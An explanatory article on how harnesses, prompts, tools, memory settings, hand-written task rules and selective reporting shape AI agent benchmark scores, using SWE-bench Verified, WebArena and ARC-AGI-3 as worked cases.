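# Hidden human intervention in AI agent evaluations: how design effort changes scores, and how to measure what a model does unaided

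## What an agent's score measures and where people enter it

An AI agent is a language model that works on a task by taking actions, reading the results and deciding what to do next. Developers compare agents on benchmarks, which are fixed sets of tasks with a rule for grading the outcome, and usually publish the result as one percentage beside the model's name. That percentage also depends on the engineers who write the instructions and software around the model, revise them after watching it fail, sometimes step in while it is working, and choose which results to publish. A company that buys access to the model may not get the months of engineering behind the score, so the score can overstate the results the company should expect. A poor set-up can also make a capable model score badly.

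The vocabulary is unsettled. Hugging Face's *Harness, Scaffold, and the AI Agent Terms Worth Getting Right* (2026) began from the complaint that people at a machine-learning conference could not agree on what "harness" and "scaffold" meant. A *model* is the trained network. It takes text in and puts text out, and it keeps no memory between calls. It can write a request to run a command, but another program has to run it. That program is the *harness*, often also called a "scaffold". It supplies the model's instructions and tools, carries out its requests, selects the model's input at each step, retries after errors and stops the run. *Agents Are Systems, Not Models* (Wiedmann, Girrbach and colleagues, 2026) defines an *agent* as a model and a harness together. Anyone who evaluates "an agent" therefore evaluates the harness and the model working together, as Anthropic's *Demystifying evals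 for AI agents* points out.

### One repair task, from prompt to grade

SWE-bench Verified is a benchmark of 500 software repairs, each drawn from a real bug report in one of twelve open-source Python projects. It dates from 2024 and is less useful than it once was, but much of the evidence about harnesses comes from it, and some of its tasks are small enough to follow. One concerns Django, a framework for building websites, whose login function, according to the bug report, queries the database even when nobody has supplied a username. The human-written fix adds a check that returns early if the username or password is missing.

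Epoch AI's *SWE-bench Verified* page describes how the research group runs such tasks. The harness starts a bare Linux container with the project's code as it stood before the fix. The container has no network access, and Epoch AI deletes the later project history because it contains the human solution. The model then receives a prompt with the bug report, a description of the repository and tools, an instruction not to modify the tests, and a budget for reading and writing, measured in tokens (word fragments).

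Suppose the model replies with a request to search the code for the login function. The harness runs the search, adds the output and a reminder of the remaining budget to the conversation, and calls the model again. This repeats until the model has edited the file and submitted its work. If the model first passes a limit of two million fresh tokens or twenty million cached tokens, the harness forces it to submit.

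Grading is the last step. OpenAI's *Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities* (2026) explains that each task has two sets of tests, which the model never sees. Tests in the first set fail on the original code and should pass after a correct repair. Tests in the second set already pass and should still pass afterward, to catch repairs that break something else. A task counts as solved only if every test passes, and the score is the share of tasks solved.

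### The score as a joint product

Five things went into that grade, so the score is a function of five arguments:

S = f(M, H, T, B, G)

Here M is the model, H the harness, T the set of tasks, B the budget of time, tokens or money, and G the grader. S is an average over repeated runs, because a model's behavior varies from run to run. In Wiedmann and colleagues' experiments on scientific tasks, about 54% of the variance in scores among genuine attempts came from differences between runs of the same configuration.

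Any of the five can change the score. When Epoch AI overhauled its harness, environments and token limits in February 2026 and re-ran key models, their scores rose significantly. The task set can also vary. Epoch AI scores only 484 of the 500 tasks because the other 16 do not run reliably on its machines. OpenAI audited the grading of 138 tasks that its o3 model did not solve consistently and found material flaws in the tests or descriptions of 59.4% of them. In one, the tests import a function by a name that is not in the bug report, so a correct fix that uses another name fails. Graders can also be too lenient. *Many SWE-bench-passing PRs would not be merged into main* (2026), from the evaluation group METR, reports that four project maintainers reviewed AI-written fixes and would not have merged many that passed the tests (a PR, or pull request, is a proposed code change).

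Published agent scores are usually reported with only the model's name, which is the central complaint of Zhang, Xu and colleagues (2026) in *Stop Comparing LLM Agents Without Disclosing the Harness*. Disclosure is even poorer on the well-known SWE-bench Verified leaderboard. Liu, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Coding Agents Have Converged*, audited 134 entries and found that only 61 had a single usable model tag. They had to infer the harness from the submission's name. Among the entries they could reconstruct, Claude 3.5 Sonnet appeared in nine harnesses with scores spanning 29.8 percentage points, while the whole top thirty spanned 8.8. Different teams built those harnesses with different amounts of effort, so the spread does not isolate the effect of the software, but it does make a score hard to interpret when only the model is named.

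Fuller reporting is not difficult. *PLE* (2026), an engineering benchmark, lists its settings in one table: fourteen models, eight harnesses with version numbers, six hours per run, three runs per task for each model-harness pairing, and the judge model.

### Where people come in

Human work affects the score through the formula's other terms, mostly H, because it has no term of its own. It does so at four different times.

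Some human intervention happens during design, before any run. Epoch AI's instruction not to modify the tests is a small example. Without it, a model might sensibly rename a method while tidying the code, then fail because the hidden tests still call the old name. The instruction gives the model something a person knows about the grader, which can raise the score without any change in the model. It would help on any task of this kind, and nobody had to study the Django bug to write it.

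Tuning between runs responds to more specific problems. *Harnesses That Improve Themselves* (2026) describes the manual version, in which developers inspect failed runs and then write better prompts, interfaces and retry loops. An engineer might notice in the logs that an agent keeps repeating a failed command, and add a rule that interrupts it after the third attempt. If those logs come from the same tasks that will produce the published score, the engineer is doing task-specific tuning, which may raise the score more than it improves the agent.

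People can also intervene during a run. For example, an agent might spend half its budget in the wrong part of Django before an operator types "look in backends.py", where the bug is. The agent then fixes the bug and passes the task. The grader checks only the final code, so the score doesn't reflect that the agent had help. The hint would appear in the transcript, the full record of the run, if someone keeps and publishes it.

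People can change a score after the runs have finished by selecting which results to report. *DFT-Agent Bench* (2026), which tests agents on quantum-mechanical calculations for materials, notes that some cells in its table of older results hold the best of many attempts, that the number of attempts varies, and that these values are not equivalent to an average over a fixed number of repeats. If an agent solves a task with probability p on each independent attempt, the chance of at least one success in k attempts is 1 − (1 − p)^k. An agent that succeeds 40% of the time on every task would therefore score about 92% on the best of five attempts.

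Reporting the best of k attempts is legitimate when the reader knows k and one success is enough for the purpose. Retrying can also be part of the agent itself. In *AI Agents That Matter*, Kapoor, Stroebl and colleagues (2024) re-ran a plain model up to five times on short programming problems, with a little more randomness each time, until its code passed the example tests supplied with the problem. This did as well as the best of the elaborate agents they compared it with. The example tests allowed their software to choose which attempt to keep, but a person who picks the best of five runs by looking at the hidden grade uses information the agent never had.

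### Three meanings of "unaided"

A software-repair model cannot open a file without a harness, so evaluators cannot test it without one. "Unaided" therefore has to mean without help beyond some baseline, and evaluators use three baselines.

One baseline is a minimal harness, such as *mini-swe-agent*, from the team behind SWE-bench. Its PyPI page describes an agent of about a hundred lines of Python that has one tool, the bash command shell, and appends every step to its history. In 2024 the team had put much more emphasis on special tools, but it came to think that stronger models no longer needed many of them. With this harness a model can score above 74% on SWE-bench Verified. The maintainers of SWE-bench run every model in the same configuration and say they do not tune it for higher scores. Center for AI Safety's *Evaluating AI Progress on SWE-Bench Pro* takes a similar approach on a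 newer benchmark, with a different command-line harness. Even a minimal harness involves design choices. Version 2 of mini-swe-agent changed how a model issues commands, and the maintainers caution that its results may not be comparable with those from version 1.

Another baseline is the maker's standard product, such as Anthropic's Claude Code or OpenAI's Codex. The user adds nothing for the task, but the maker has added a great deal and has often designed the harness and the model to work together. Epoch AI's *Why benchmarking is hard* recommends a standardized harness for comparing models and the leading products for measuring frontier capabilities. Comparing two makers' products is a fair way to judge the products, but it cannot settle which model is better.

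Read most literally, an "unaided" model is one working in a harness it wrote itself. In *Self-Harness*, Zhang, Zhang and colleagues (2026) start a fixed model in a minimal harness, group its failures by cause, and have the same model propose small edits to the harness. They keep an edit only if it raises the pass rate on at least one of two sets of tasks and lowers it on neither. People still wrote this procedure. *Multi-Task Self-Evolving Harnesses with the Agent as Its Own Optimizer* (2026) notes that in most such systems the component proposing changes runs on a fixed harness that people designed, often with other human-designed steps around it. A model that has edited its harness this way has also had graded practice that a model in a plain minimal harness has not, so their scores measure different things.

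### Acquired skill and built-in skill

The concern that developers' work can raise a system's score predates language-model agents. In *On the Measure of Intelligence* (2019), François Chollet argued that skill at a task is poor evidence of intelligence, because developers can produce it with enough training data or built-in knowledge. One of his examples is ANALOGY, a 1960s program that solved geometric puzzles like those in human intelligence tests. Chollet observed that when developers can study such puzzles and write the solution into the program, the developers have solved the puzzles.

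Chollet defined two kinds of generalization to separate the cases. *System-centric generalization* is the ability of a learning system to handle situations it has not encountered. *Developer-aware generalization* is the ability to handle situations that neither the system nor its developer has encountered. If an engineer studies a hundred benchmark tasks and writes what they have in common into a harness, the model's success on those tasks counts only as system-centric generalization, because the engineer had seen the tasks even though the model had not. Chollet's remedy was to test on tasks unknown to both the system and its developers, a principle behind the ARC puzzles that eventually led to ARC-AGI-3.

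Training data can contain information about a test, just as a harness can. When given a fragment of the Django bug report, OpenAI's GPT-5.2 reproduced the fix from memory, including the exact condition that the human programmer had added. Every frontier model that OpenAI examined could recall details of at least some SWE-bench Verified tasks. This contamination and the faulty tests were among OpenAI's reasons for abandoning the benchmark. Using a minimal harness does not prevent contamination from training data.

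Developer-aware generalization, however, is a property of the whole system. Chollet's definition covers even a program of hand-written rules that learns nothing, if it works on cases its author never saw. Held-out tasks, which the builders do not see until the agent is scored, can therefore show that an agent's skill extends beyond what its builders knew, but not how much of that skill comes from the model and how much from the harness.

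### A worked example

Suppose a model solves 40% of a 500-task benchmark in a minimal harness and 65% in one that an engineer spent 200 hours building. The budget and grader are the same, and nobody intervened or picked favourable runs. The standard error on each score is about two points, so the gap is unlikely to be due to chance.

The 40% score is evidence of what the model does with a short prompt and a shell, and of how it compares with other models in the same harness. It doesn't show that the remaining 60% of the tasks are beyond the model, since the model must have solved some of them to score 65%.

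The 65% is the score of an agent, meaning this model in this harness, on these tasks. A firm that plans to use the same harness should care more about that score than about the 40%. So should a safety evaluator who wants to know what a determined user could get out of the model. Such an evaluator may deliberately add still more effort, a practice known as elicitation. But "the model scores 65%" is false under the minimal reading of "unaided", and a rival model's 55% in a different harness does not show that the rival is weaker.

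The 25-point difference measures what the engineer's harness added for this model on these tasks. The average gain was one point for every eight hours of work, although most of it may well have come from the first few hours. The harness would score nothing without a model, so the 65 points can't be divided into 40 for the model and 25 for the engineer. Another model might also gain a different amount from the same harness. Liu and colleagues found two pairs of harnesses whose order reversed when the model changed.

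If the engineer spent those 200 hours studying failed runs on these same 500 tasks, the 65% may not carry over to other tasks. Suppose the minimal harness again scores 40% on 500 fresh tasks of equal difficulty, and the engineered one scores 50%. Then about ten points of the original gain came from engineering that carries over and about fifteen from familiarity with the old tasks, so a buyer should expect 50%. If the engineered harness had instead scored 64% on the fresh tasks, the engineer would have built something generally useful, but the model's score in the minimal harness would still be 40%.

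## How prompts, tools and memory change a score

The engineer in the worked example set out to raise a score, but people also change scores unintentionally through seemingly routine technical choices about how the prompt asks for an answer, which tools the model can call, how long the software waits for a reply, and what it carries from one step to the next. Anyone who writes a harness has to make these choices, even without having seen the test. Some hardly affect the score, but in the best-documented case, memory made a difference of more than 35 points.

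### Prompts and the reading of answers

GPQA-Diamond, a set of 198 multiple-choice science questions, is one of the simplest benchmarks to run, because the evaluator needs only the question, four options and an instruction to answer. Yet Epoch AI found that four popular software packages run it in four different ways. Two tell the model to finish with a line like "Answer: C", and the other two word the request differently. The temperature setting, which controls how random the model's word choices are, also varies between packages, from 0 to 1.

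Epoch AI varied the prompt and temperature for gpt-oss, an open-weight model from OpenAI, and the average scores ranged from 74% to 80%. With 198 questions, a score near 77% has a standard error of about three points, so chance could easily produce that spread. Epoch AI saw similar variation when it changed nothing. Prompt wording had more effect on older models, and Epoch AI warns that it can still have a large effect on agents. An agent acts on its instructions at every step, rather than answering a single multiple-choice question, so a sentence that leads it to check its work before submitting can change the outcome of the run.

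The software then has to find the answer in the model's reply, usually with a pattern-matching rule. If the rule looks for "Answer: C" and the model writes "so the correct option is C", the software marks a right answer wrong. A looser rule, such as taking the last letter between A and D, would sometimes credit a model that never settled on an answer.

Misreading an agent's reply does more damage, because the software acts on it. In the game benchmark ARC-AGI-3, the software executes the last action named in the reply. If a model writes "ACTION3, because ACTION1 would hit the wall", the software may execute ACTION1, the move the model meant to avoid.

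### Tools

Tools determine which steps an agent can take and how easily a small slip becomes a failure. Suppose a file editor accepts a change only if the model reproduces the old text exactly. A model that finds the right repair but miscopies one space gets an error, and may use up its budget trying to get past it. An editor that ignored differences in spacing would have accepted the same repair. Tools can also do work that the model does badly. For example, a model that loses count of the cells in a large grid can run code to count them.

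Epoch AI reports that switching only the harness changes SWE-bench Verified scores by up to 11% for GPT-5 and up to 15% for Kimi K2 Thinking, an open-weight model. Switching the harness changes both the prompts and the tools, so these figures don't isolate the effect of the tools. Epoch AI considers the harness the biggest influence on an agent's score and finds that weaker models depend on it more.

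### Timeouts, retries and the route to the model

Evaluators usually access a model over the internet through an interface called an API, and the choice of API can affect the score. According to Epoch AI, OpenAI reported up to 3% better results on SWE-bench Verified with its newer Responses API. The Chinese developer MiniMax reported that scores on tau-bench, a test of simulated customer service, differed by 23 percentage points between its own API and the standard one that most evaluators use.

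An open-weight model's score can also depend on which company hosts it. Epoch AI ran popular open models through different hosts on GPQA-Diamond, with four runs per setting and up to three retries after an error, and found that every model's scores differed between hosts. Some hosts rejected requests that came too fast, and others returned empty or shortened replies. The larger gpt-oss model needs more than 32,000 tokens to do GPQA-Diamond properly, so a host with a lower limit would cut it off before it answered. One host never received the setting for how much the model should reason, so the model scored the same at all three levels. A few replies ran past the ten-minute timeout.

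In this experiment, Epoch AI counted any remaining errors as wrong answers because it wanted to expose the hosts' faults. Before it publishes a model's score, it resolves nearly all such errors. If an evaluator skips that step, the host's failures lower the model's score.

Retries matter more in long runs. Suppose 1% of calls fail at random and a run needs 100 calls. Without retries, only about 37% of runs reach the end. Allowing one retry per call raises that to 99%. These retries repeat requests that never got through, so they don't give the model a second attempt at the task.

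### What the agent remembers

A model keeps nothing between calls, so the harness has to resend any earlier part of the run that the model is to use. Most current models write private reasoning before their visible reply, and a harness can return that reasoning at the next step or discard it. If it is discarded, the model's next input includes its past actions but not the reasoning behind them.

A long run eventually fills the context window, the amount of text a model can take in at once. The harness can end the run there, but then a run that would have succeeded counts as a failure. It can also drop the oldest messages, a method called *truncation*, or replace them with a summary, which OpenAI calls *compaction*. In a prize-winning paper described in *ARC Prize 2026* (Faisal, 2026), Alexis Fox and co-authors instead keep the complete history outside the context and let the model search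 it with code.

Truncation can delete the observation that explained how a game works, while a summary can leave out a detail that is needed later. These losses matter a great deal when the player has to discover the game's rules, though they would make little difference on a test of separate questions.

### Games without instructions

In March 2026, ARC Prize, a nonprofit that Chollet co-founded, released ARC-AGI-3, a set of 135 small puzzle games. The player sees a 64-by-64 grid of cells in sixteen colors, can use up to five keys and an undo button, and can click any cell. Nobody explains the controls, the rules or the goal. The first level of each game is an easy introduction, and later levels combine mechanics from earlier ones.

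A model receives each grid as text. The technical report, *ARC-AGI-3* (2026), prints the full prompt, which is five short sentences long and begins "You are playing a game. Your goal is to win." The prompt also includes a notice that the model's entire reply will carry over to the next turn. ARC Prize supplies no tools. It publishes 25 of the games and tests commercial models on 55 others, the semi-private set, whose contents the model companies agree not to retain. It reserves the remaining 55 for its competition.

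Players earn points for efficiency as well as success. For each level that an agent completes, let a be the number of actions it took and h the human baseline, which is roughly the median for people who completed the level on first meeting the game. The level score is

S = min(1.15, (h / a)²)

According to *VISTA* (2026), which tests a harness for visual reasoning, the formula in the official scoring software gives an unfinished level zero. The formula printed in the technical report applies the cap before squaring, which would allow scores above the report's stated maximum of 115%.

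Because the ratio of baseline actions to agent actions is squared, an agent that takes twice as many actions as the baseline earns 25% of the credit, and one that takes ten times as many earns 1%. Later levels count for more, so in a game with five levels the weights run from 1 to 5. The game score is the weighted average of the level scores, capped at the weighted share of levels completed. The final score is the average over all games.

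An agent that clears the first three levels of such a game at twice the human action count and then gets stuck scores (1 + 2 + 3) × 0.25 / 15, or 10%. If it had matched the human count on those levels, it would have scored 6/15, or 40%. The extra moves an agent makes to rediscover a rule therefore lower its score sharply, even if it succeeds in the end.

ARC Prize also stops an agent once it uses five times the human action count on a level. Completing the level at that point would earn only 4% of its credit, so the technical report calls the cutoff's effect negligible. But the agent then can't attempt the later levels, which carry more weight.

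*Transforming Integer Grids to Spatial Intuition* (2026) points out that the score penalizes exploratory moves quadratically but ignores any computation between them. This favors a harness that helps the model remember past moves or lets it rehearse future moves in code.

### Why GPT-5.6 Sol did badly

When the benchmark was released, the best model, Claude Opus 4.6, scored 0.5%. Two months later, ARC Prize's *Analyzing GPT-5.5 & Opus 4.7 with ARC-AGI-3* examined 160 replays and reasoning traces to explain why GPT-5.5 scored only 0.43% and Opus 4.7 only 0.18%. It attributed the failures to the models. In one game, GPT-5.5 correctly identified that objects moved as mirror images but kept returning to theories based on Tetris, Frogger and Pong. Both models sometimes identified what an action did without working out the rule behind it. They also often completed a level without learning anything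 they could use on the next.

GPT-5.6 Sol, released in July, scored 7.8% on the semi-private set. The low score puzzled OpenAI because the model had solved open problems in mathematics and finished a Pokémon game. OpenAI researchers Ilan Bigio and Ted Sanders examined the runs, and the company's *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (2026) attributes much of the low score to the harness.

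The official harness discarded the model's private reasoning after every action. Suppose that on move 12 Sol worked out that ACTION3 rotates a piece and that the piece's blue side has to face the exit. If its visible reply contained only a brief note and the command, on move 13 it would have a record of pressing ACTION3 but not of what it had concluded. It would have to work out the game again, using more tokens to think or more actions to experiment. The scoring formula squared the effect of those extra actions.

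The harness also dropped the oldest messages once the conversation passed 175,000 characters. A single grid has 4,096 cells, so even at one character per cell, the conversation could hold at most 42 grids, and a game can easily take more moves than that. Once the early grids were dropped, Sol could no longer use them to reconstruct its lost reasoning.

OpenAI reran the 25 public games through its Responses API, retaining the model's reasoning and summarizing long histories. Sol's score rose from 13.3% to 38.3%, and it used about a sixth as many output tokens. Sol completed all six levels of one game in which no frontier model on the official leaderboard had got past the first. The new harness measured its limit in tokens instead of characters, but OpenAI says the two units are nearly equal here because its models use about one token for each character in the grids.

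Sol wrote far fewer output tokens under the new settings, which supports OpenAI's explanation. We would expect that drop if Sol no longer had to start afresh on every move, but not if the settings had only let it think for longer. OpenAI gives one score for both changes, so the experiment doesn't show how much each contributed. Even with its memory restored, Sol scored below the 48% that OpenAI estimates the average human tester would get.

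The result also casts doubt on part of ARC Prize's May analysis. GPT-5.5 often reopened settled questions, as would be expected if it lost its conclusions after every move, although OpenAI did not report rerunning GPT-5.5 to check this. Forgetting explains Opus 4.7's behavior less well, because that model more often formed a wrong theory early and stuck to it.

A third result for Sol on the same public games was higher still, at 95.35%. In *Frontier Models with Our Harness Achieve ~99% on ARC-AGI-3 Public*, Zeng, Wang and colleagues used a harness that had models write each game's rules as a program, test the program against what happened in the game, and use it to plan moves. When a game scored below 80, the team reran it at a higher reasoning setting and kept the better result, which raised the total somewhat. More importantly, their harness contains a strategy that people wrote for learning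 unfamiliar games, while OpenAI's two settings contain no strategy.

### GPT-6 Astra in two harnesses

ARC Prize responded by testing models in two ways. Its *Official Testing Policy* defines the *Standard harness* as a minimal interface, the same for every company's model, that lets the model carry forward notes it chooses to keep. The *Provider Adapter harness* uses the memory features the model's maker designed, such as retained reasoning and compaction. Neither harness gives the model code execution or web search by default.

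When OpenAI released GPT-6 Astra in September 2026, ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* gave results for both harnesses on the semi-private games. The "reasoning effort" setting controls how much the model thinks before it replies.

| Reasoning effort | Score, Standard | Score, Provider Adapter | Cost, Standard | Cost, Provider Adapter |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| max | 62.7% | 98.6% | $26,098 | $17,332 |
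| xhigh | 59.3% | 98.4% | $37,317 | $18,147 |
| high | 54.8% | 99.9% | $40,705 | $18,817 |
| medium | 38.6% | 98.4% | $48,090 | $19,285 |
| low | 17.5% | 98.0% | $38,166 | $21,298 |
| none | 35.2% | 96.7% | $49,791 | $23,457 |

Runs at different reasoning efforts differed by up to 45 points in the Standard harness, but only by up to about three in the Provider Adapter. Astra with reasoning set to "none" and the maker's memory features scored 34 points higher than Astra at maximum effort without them. ARC Prize's policy is to run each test only once, so the small differences among the Provider Adapter scores may well be noise. The odd result that "none" beat "low" in the Standard harness could also be noise.

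The rise from 35.2% to 96.7% in the bottom row is hard to explain by retained reasoning alone. If the model did no private reasoning at that setting, the adapter had none to preserve. The gain may have come from better handling of the visible history, or the model may still have done some hidden reasoning. ARC Prize does not separate the effect of retained reasoning from that of compaction, so we can't tell from the table which explanation is right.

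The Provider Adapter, which produced the better results, also cost about $8,800 to $28,800 less at every level of effort. It was about 3.66 times faster across all the public and semi-private runs, and it used 49% fewer tokens in the cases that both harnesses solved. More reasoning usually lowered the cost too, probably because a model that works out a game sooner makes fewer moves, and every move requires another call.

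The 99.9% run cost about $340 per game. ARC Prize paid its human testers about $13 per game attempted, plus $5 for each one completed. All twelve runs exceeded the $10,000 limit in ARC Prize's testing policy.

### Two tests in one comparison

OpenAI's launch announcement gave Astra's ARC-AGI-3 score as 99.9%. That score came from the Provider Adapter, while Sol's official 7.8% came from the Standard harness. Comparing them directly made it look as though scores had risen 92 points in two months. TNW made this mistake in its own launch coverage and explains it in *OpenAI’s AGI number came from a harness, not the model*.

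In the Standard harness, at maximum effort and on the same set of games, Sol scores 7.8% and Astra scores 62.7%. Changing only the model therefore adds 54.9 points. The other 37.2 points are the difference between Astra's best run in the Standard harness and its best run in the Provider Adapter.

Comparing the two models with their maker's memory features would require Sol's score in the Provider Adapter on the semi-private games. The nearest figure is OpenAI's 38.3% on the public games, which would put the difference between the models at about 60 points. That estimate is rough because the two sets of games differ. ARC Prize's technical report says the public games are easier than the semi-private ones, but its current testing policy says they are harder. Sol's official scores, 13.3% on the public set and 7.8% on the semi-private set, fit the technical report. On either comparison Astra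 was a very large improvement, so TNW's headline gives the harness too much credit for the result.

An earlier claim also mixed scores from two different tests. In July, The Decoder's *OpenAI claims GPT-5.6 Sol beats Opus 5 on ARC-AGI-3* compared Sol's 38.3% with the 30.2% scored by Anthropic's Claude Opus 5. Sol had played the public games with OpenAI's memory settings, while Opus 5's figure was an official ARC Prize score, which comes from the semi-private games.

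### Results since September

Readers can easily repeat such comparisons using the list of scores in ARC Prize's *Results*, which gives one ARC-AGI-3 number for each model and doesn't name the harness, although ARC Prize promises in its testing policy to label every result clearly. The same column shows GPT-5.6 at 7.78% and GPT-6 at 99.95%. By November 20 the list also showed GPT-6.2 at 100%, Google's Gemini 4 Carbon at 99.09% and Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2 at 97.72%.

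The leading companies rank in a different order in the Standard harness. According to Faisal's report on the results ARC Prize released on December 4, Fable 5.2 leads with 81.2%. GPT-6.2 Astra scores 70.3% in the Standard harness and 100% with its adapter. Gemini 4 Argon, a sibling of Carbon, scores 49.8% in the Standard harness and 97.5% with its adapter.

Moving from the Standard harness to the adapter therefore raises GPT-6.2 Astra's score by about 30 points and Gemini 4 Argon's by 48. If Fable 5.2's listed score also came from an adapter, as seems likely, its gain is only about 17 points. So the Standard harness lowers some models' scores much more than others'. However, the adapter scores are now so close to 100% that they hardly distinguish the best models.

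### A neutral interface or the maker's own

ARC Prize argues that the Standard harness makes scores comparable. If every model receives the same text under the same rules, a difference in score can't come from one company having built better software around its model. The foundation also holds that a future general intelligence should be able to solve these games under the same conditions, without extra human help. Its early tests gave it another reason to distrust harnesses built for particular games. One built for a few of the games raised Opus 4.6's score from 0% to 97.1% on one game but made no difference on another.

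OpenAI objects that the plain interface misrepresents how its models work. It trains them to reason privately across many steps, with that reasoning kept in the conversation, and deploys them the same way in ChatGPT and Codex. A test that removes the reasoning after every action measures the model under conditions it was not trained for and few customers use. OpenAI says it has also seen surprisingly low scores on other public benchmarks when a generic harness dropped the reasoning. It recommends that evaluators use its newer API and its own settings, which is convenient because it sells access to both, but the token counts and ARC Prize's later results support the technical point.

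In his reply, as The Decoder reports it, Chollet ruled out harnesses that people build for the benchmark or that contain knowledge of its format. He allowed general API settings that any customer can use and that nobody developed for ARC-AGI-3. He conceded that different settings for different companies could create a parity problem, but accepted this "as long as the settings and the cost are clearly reported".

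By that standard, retaining memory seems more like removing a handicap than giving help. The harness returns text that the model itself wrote. No person has added facts about the games to it, and the same setting works for writing software or answering email. The human testers who set the baseline also remembered their own thoughts from one move to the next. ARC Prize aims to give people and machines the same test, and a person who forgot every unspoken thought after each move would be taking a much harder one.

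The Standard harness still carries over the model's visible reply, so a model that knows this can write down what it needs. Astra invented a compact notation to record the positions of objects, the rules and its unfinished plans, and reached 62.7% without the adapter. Keeping good notes under a constraint is a real ability, and it matters whenever an agent has to hand its work to another agent or to a person. But a low Standard score can mean either that a model cannot learn the game or that it learned the game and failed to write down what it learned. The second problem is much easier for a developer to fix.

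Compaction is also less clear-cut than retained reasoning. Engineers decided when and how to summarize, and a good summarizer could make a mediocre model look better at long tasks. But the design is general, and customers of the same service get the same benefit.

Letting a model run code is a larger change. ARC Prize also ran Astra in PRO-LONG, a harness that let the model write and run programs in a sandbox. For a maze game with guards, Astra wrote a navigation program, then added others for combat and the guards' patrols, and checked its predictions against what happened in the game. Astra wrote all of this code itself, so in one sense the work was its own. But the human testers had no code interpreter or even a scratch pad, and the scoring rule doesn't count moves that an agent tries out in a simulation. ARC Prize therefore treats these results as the combined performance of the model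 and its tools.

Using the maker's memory features also leaves evaluators with less evidence of how the model reached its score. In the Standard harness, ARC Prize could read Astra's notes and publish examples that show how it kept track of a game. Astra scored higher with the Provider Adapter, but ARC Prize can't see the reasoning that the adapter carries from one move to the next.

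## Rules and tuning written for the test

In mid-2024 a system called STeP topped the WebArena leaderboard. WebArena has 812 tasks, such as posting a question to a forum about New York, which agents carry out on working copies of six websites. STeP completed 35.8% of them, more than double the score of the best agent that WebArena's creators had tested and over ten points ahead of the next entry.

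In *AI Agents That Matter*, Kapoor and colleagues explain how it got there. STeP's developers had written procedures for specific tasks in the benchmark. For example, several tasks on the copy of Reddit involve opening a user's profile, and STeP had a rule for forming the profile's address by adding "/user/" and the person's name to the site's base address. The model didn't need to find out where the site keeps its profiles, because someone who knew the tasks had already done that. The rule therefore contains part of a solution, unlike the memory settings that helped GPT-5.6 Sol, which contained nothing about any game.

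Such rules make an agent fragile. If a website reorganizes its addresses, the profile rule stops working. A long task may use dozens of rules, and if each rule works 98% of the time, thirty in a row will all work only about 55% of the time. WebArena's copies of the sites never change, so the benchmark can't expose this weakness.

The 35.8% score had other problems. STeP's developers left out eight tasks, and their scoring code marked some failures as successes. The Reddit copy also limits how often an agent can post, so some tasks were likely to fail because they came right after others, which would have lowered the score.

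### Hints and special tools

A developer can also put knowledge of the tasks into the prompt, and a benchmark's creators sometimes do this by accident. One task in SWE-Bench Pro, a set of software repairs, concerned an error in the email program Tutanota. The instructions told the agent to update the error-handling block around a particular decryption function, which revealed where the fault was and what kind of code to change. *SWE-Bench Pro V2* (Dan, Da and colleagues, 2026) replaced this with a description of how the program should behave when decryption fails. It rewrote 18 tasks and dropped four more because of leaked detail.

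The rewritten instructions had to state any behavior the hidden tests checked, but not how the human programmer had achieved it. The first requirement mattered more often. In 119 of the repaired tasks, the tests demanded something the instructions had never mentioned, such as an exact value or a name. Adding that information makes the test fairer because an agent has to know what counts as success, but a hint about how to succeed leaves less for the agent to work out itself.

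Tools can also contain hints. *PRO-LONG* (Fox, Wang and colleagues, 2026) describes a harness for the dungeon game NetHack that gives the model ready-made commands for pathfinding and automatic exploration. The ARC-AGI-3 harness by Zeng and colleagues, which had models write each game's rules as a program, replaces the standard tools of Claude Code with twelve custom ones. Faisal reports that the runner-up in an ARC-AGI-3 contest in June used fixed rules to steer exploratory clicks toward small, rare-colored shapes that look like buttons. Each of these tools contains something a person had learned about that type of game, though not the answer to a task, so a model that uses it doesn't have to learn the same thing itself.

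### What to hold out

Kapoor and colleagues point out that a program could get every answer right on many agent benchmarks by looking them up in a table. Most of these benchmarks have only a few hundred tasks, so the table could be short. They consider this a much more serious problem than contaminated training data, because a developer can program an answer directly into an agent, while a model that saw the answer once in training may not remember it. People would soon notice a lookup table, but subtler versions, such as STeP's rules, are hard to detect from a score.

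Held-out tasks are the standard defense against tuning to the test. For agents, it is hard to decide how different these tasks should be from the ones developers have seen. Kapoor and colleagues argue that this depends on how general the agent is supposed to be. They distinguished four levels of generality and counted how many of 17 benchmarks held out the right kind of material for their level.

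| What the agent is for | Example | What to hold out | Benchmarks that did so |
|---|---|---|---|
| One fixed type of problem | US grade-school math | New problems of the same type | 1 of 1 |
| One task under changing conditions | Booking flights on a site that may change its layout | Problems from changed conditions | 3 of 6 |
| Any task in one domain | Using the web | Different tasks | 1 of 8 |
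| Several domains | Using the web and controlling a robot | Whole domains | 0 of 2 |

Only five of the 17 benchmarks passed, including some whose creators had only said they intended to add suitable held-out tasks. Seven had no held-out tasks and no announced plans to add any.

WebArena should have held out versions of its six sites with changed layouts and addresses if it is meant to test whether an agent can do a known set of jobs reliably, or sites that the agent's developers have never seen if it is meant to test whether an agent can use the web. Kapoor and colleagues expected STeP's accuracy to fall drastically on new sites because none of its rules would apply. They didn't run that experiment, but a rule about Reddit's addresses seems unlikely to help on an airline's website.

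They put the responsibility on benchmark designers, reasoning that building one test without shortcuts is easier than inspecting every agent for them. The ARC-AGI-3 team came close to following that advice by making the private games deliberately different from the public ones.

### Two kinds of overfitting

The technical report *ARC-AGI-3* distinguishes two ways of fitting a system too closely to the benchmark. One is *task-specific overfitting*, which happens when someone who knows the public games builds or trains an agent and scores it on those same games. To show how far this can go, ARC Prize released a "harness" that gets 100% on all 25 public games by replaying moves that people had recorded. This works because the games always respond to the same moves in the same way. The harness needs no model, and it would have no moves to replay on a game without a recording. ARC Prize therefore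 excludes public-set scores from its official leaderboard.

*Domain-specific overfitting* happens when someone prepares an agent for ARC-AGI-3 games in general. Suppose a prompt tells the model that the first level introduces the controls, that it should try each key once, and that later levels combine what it has learned. This advice would help as much on private games as on public ones, but it wouldn't help the model repair software. Testing on held-out games therefore can't detect this kind of overfitting. An evaluator would have to test the harness on something other than ARC-AGI-3 to find out whether it has made the system better at learning unfamiliar things.

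ARC Prize deals with this second problem by omitting from its official leaderboard systems that someone has prepared specially for the benchmark. A separate community leaderboard lists self-reported scores that the foundation doesn't check. ARC Prize defines special preparation very broadly, including even the choice of tools if a person chose them with these games in mind.

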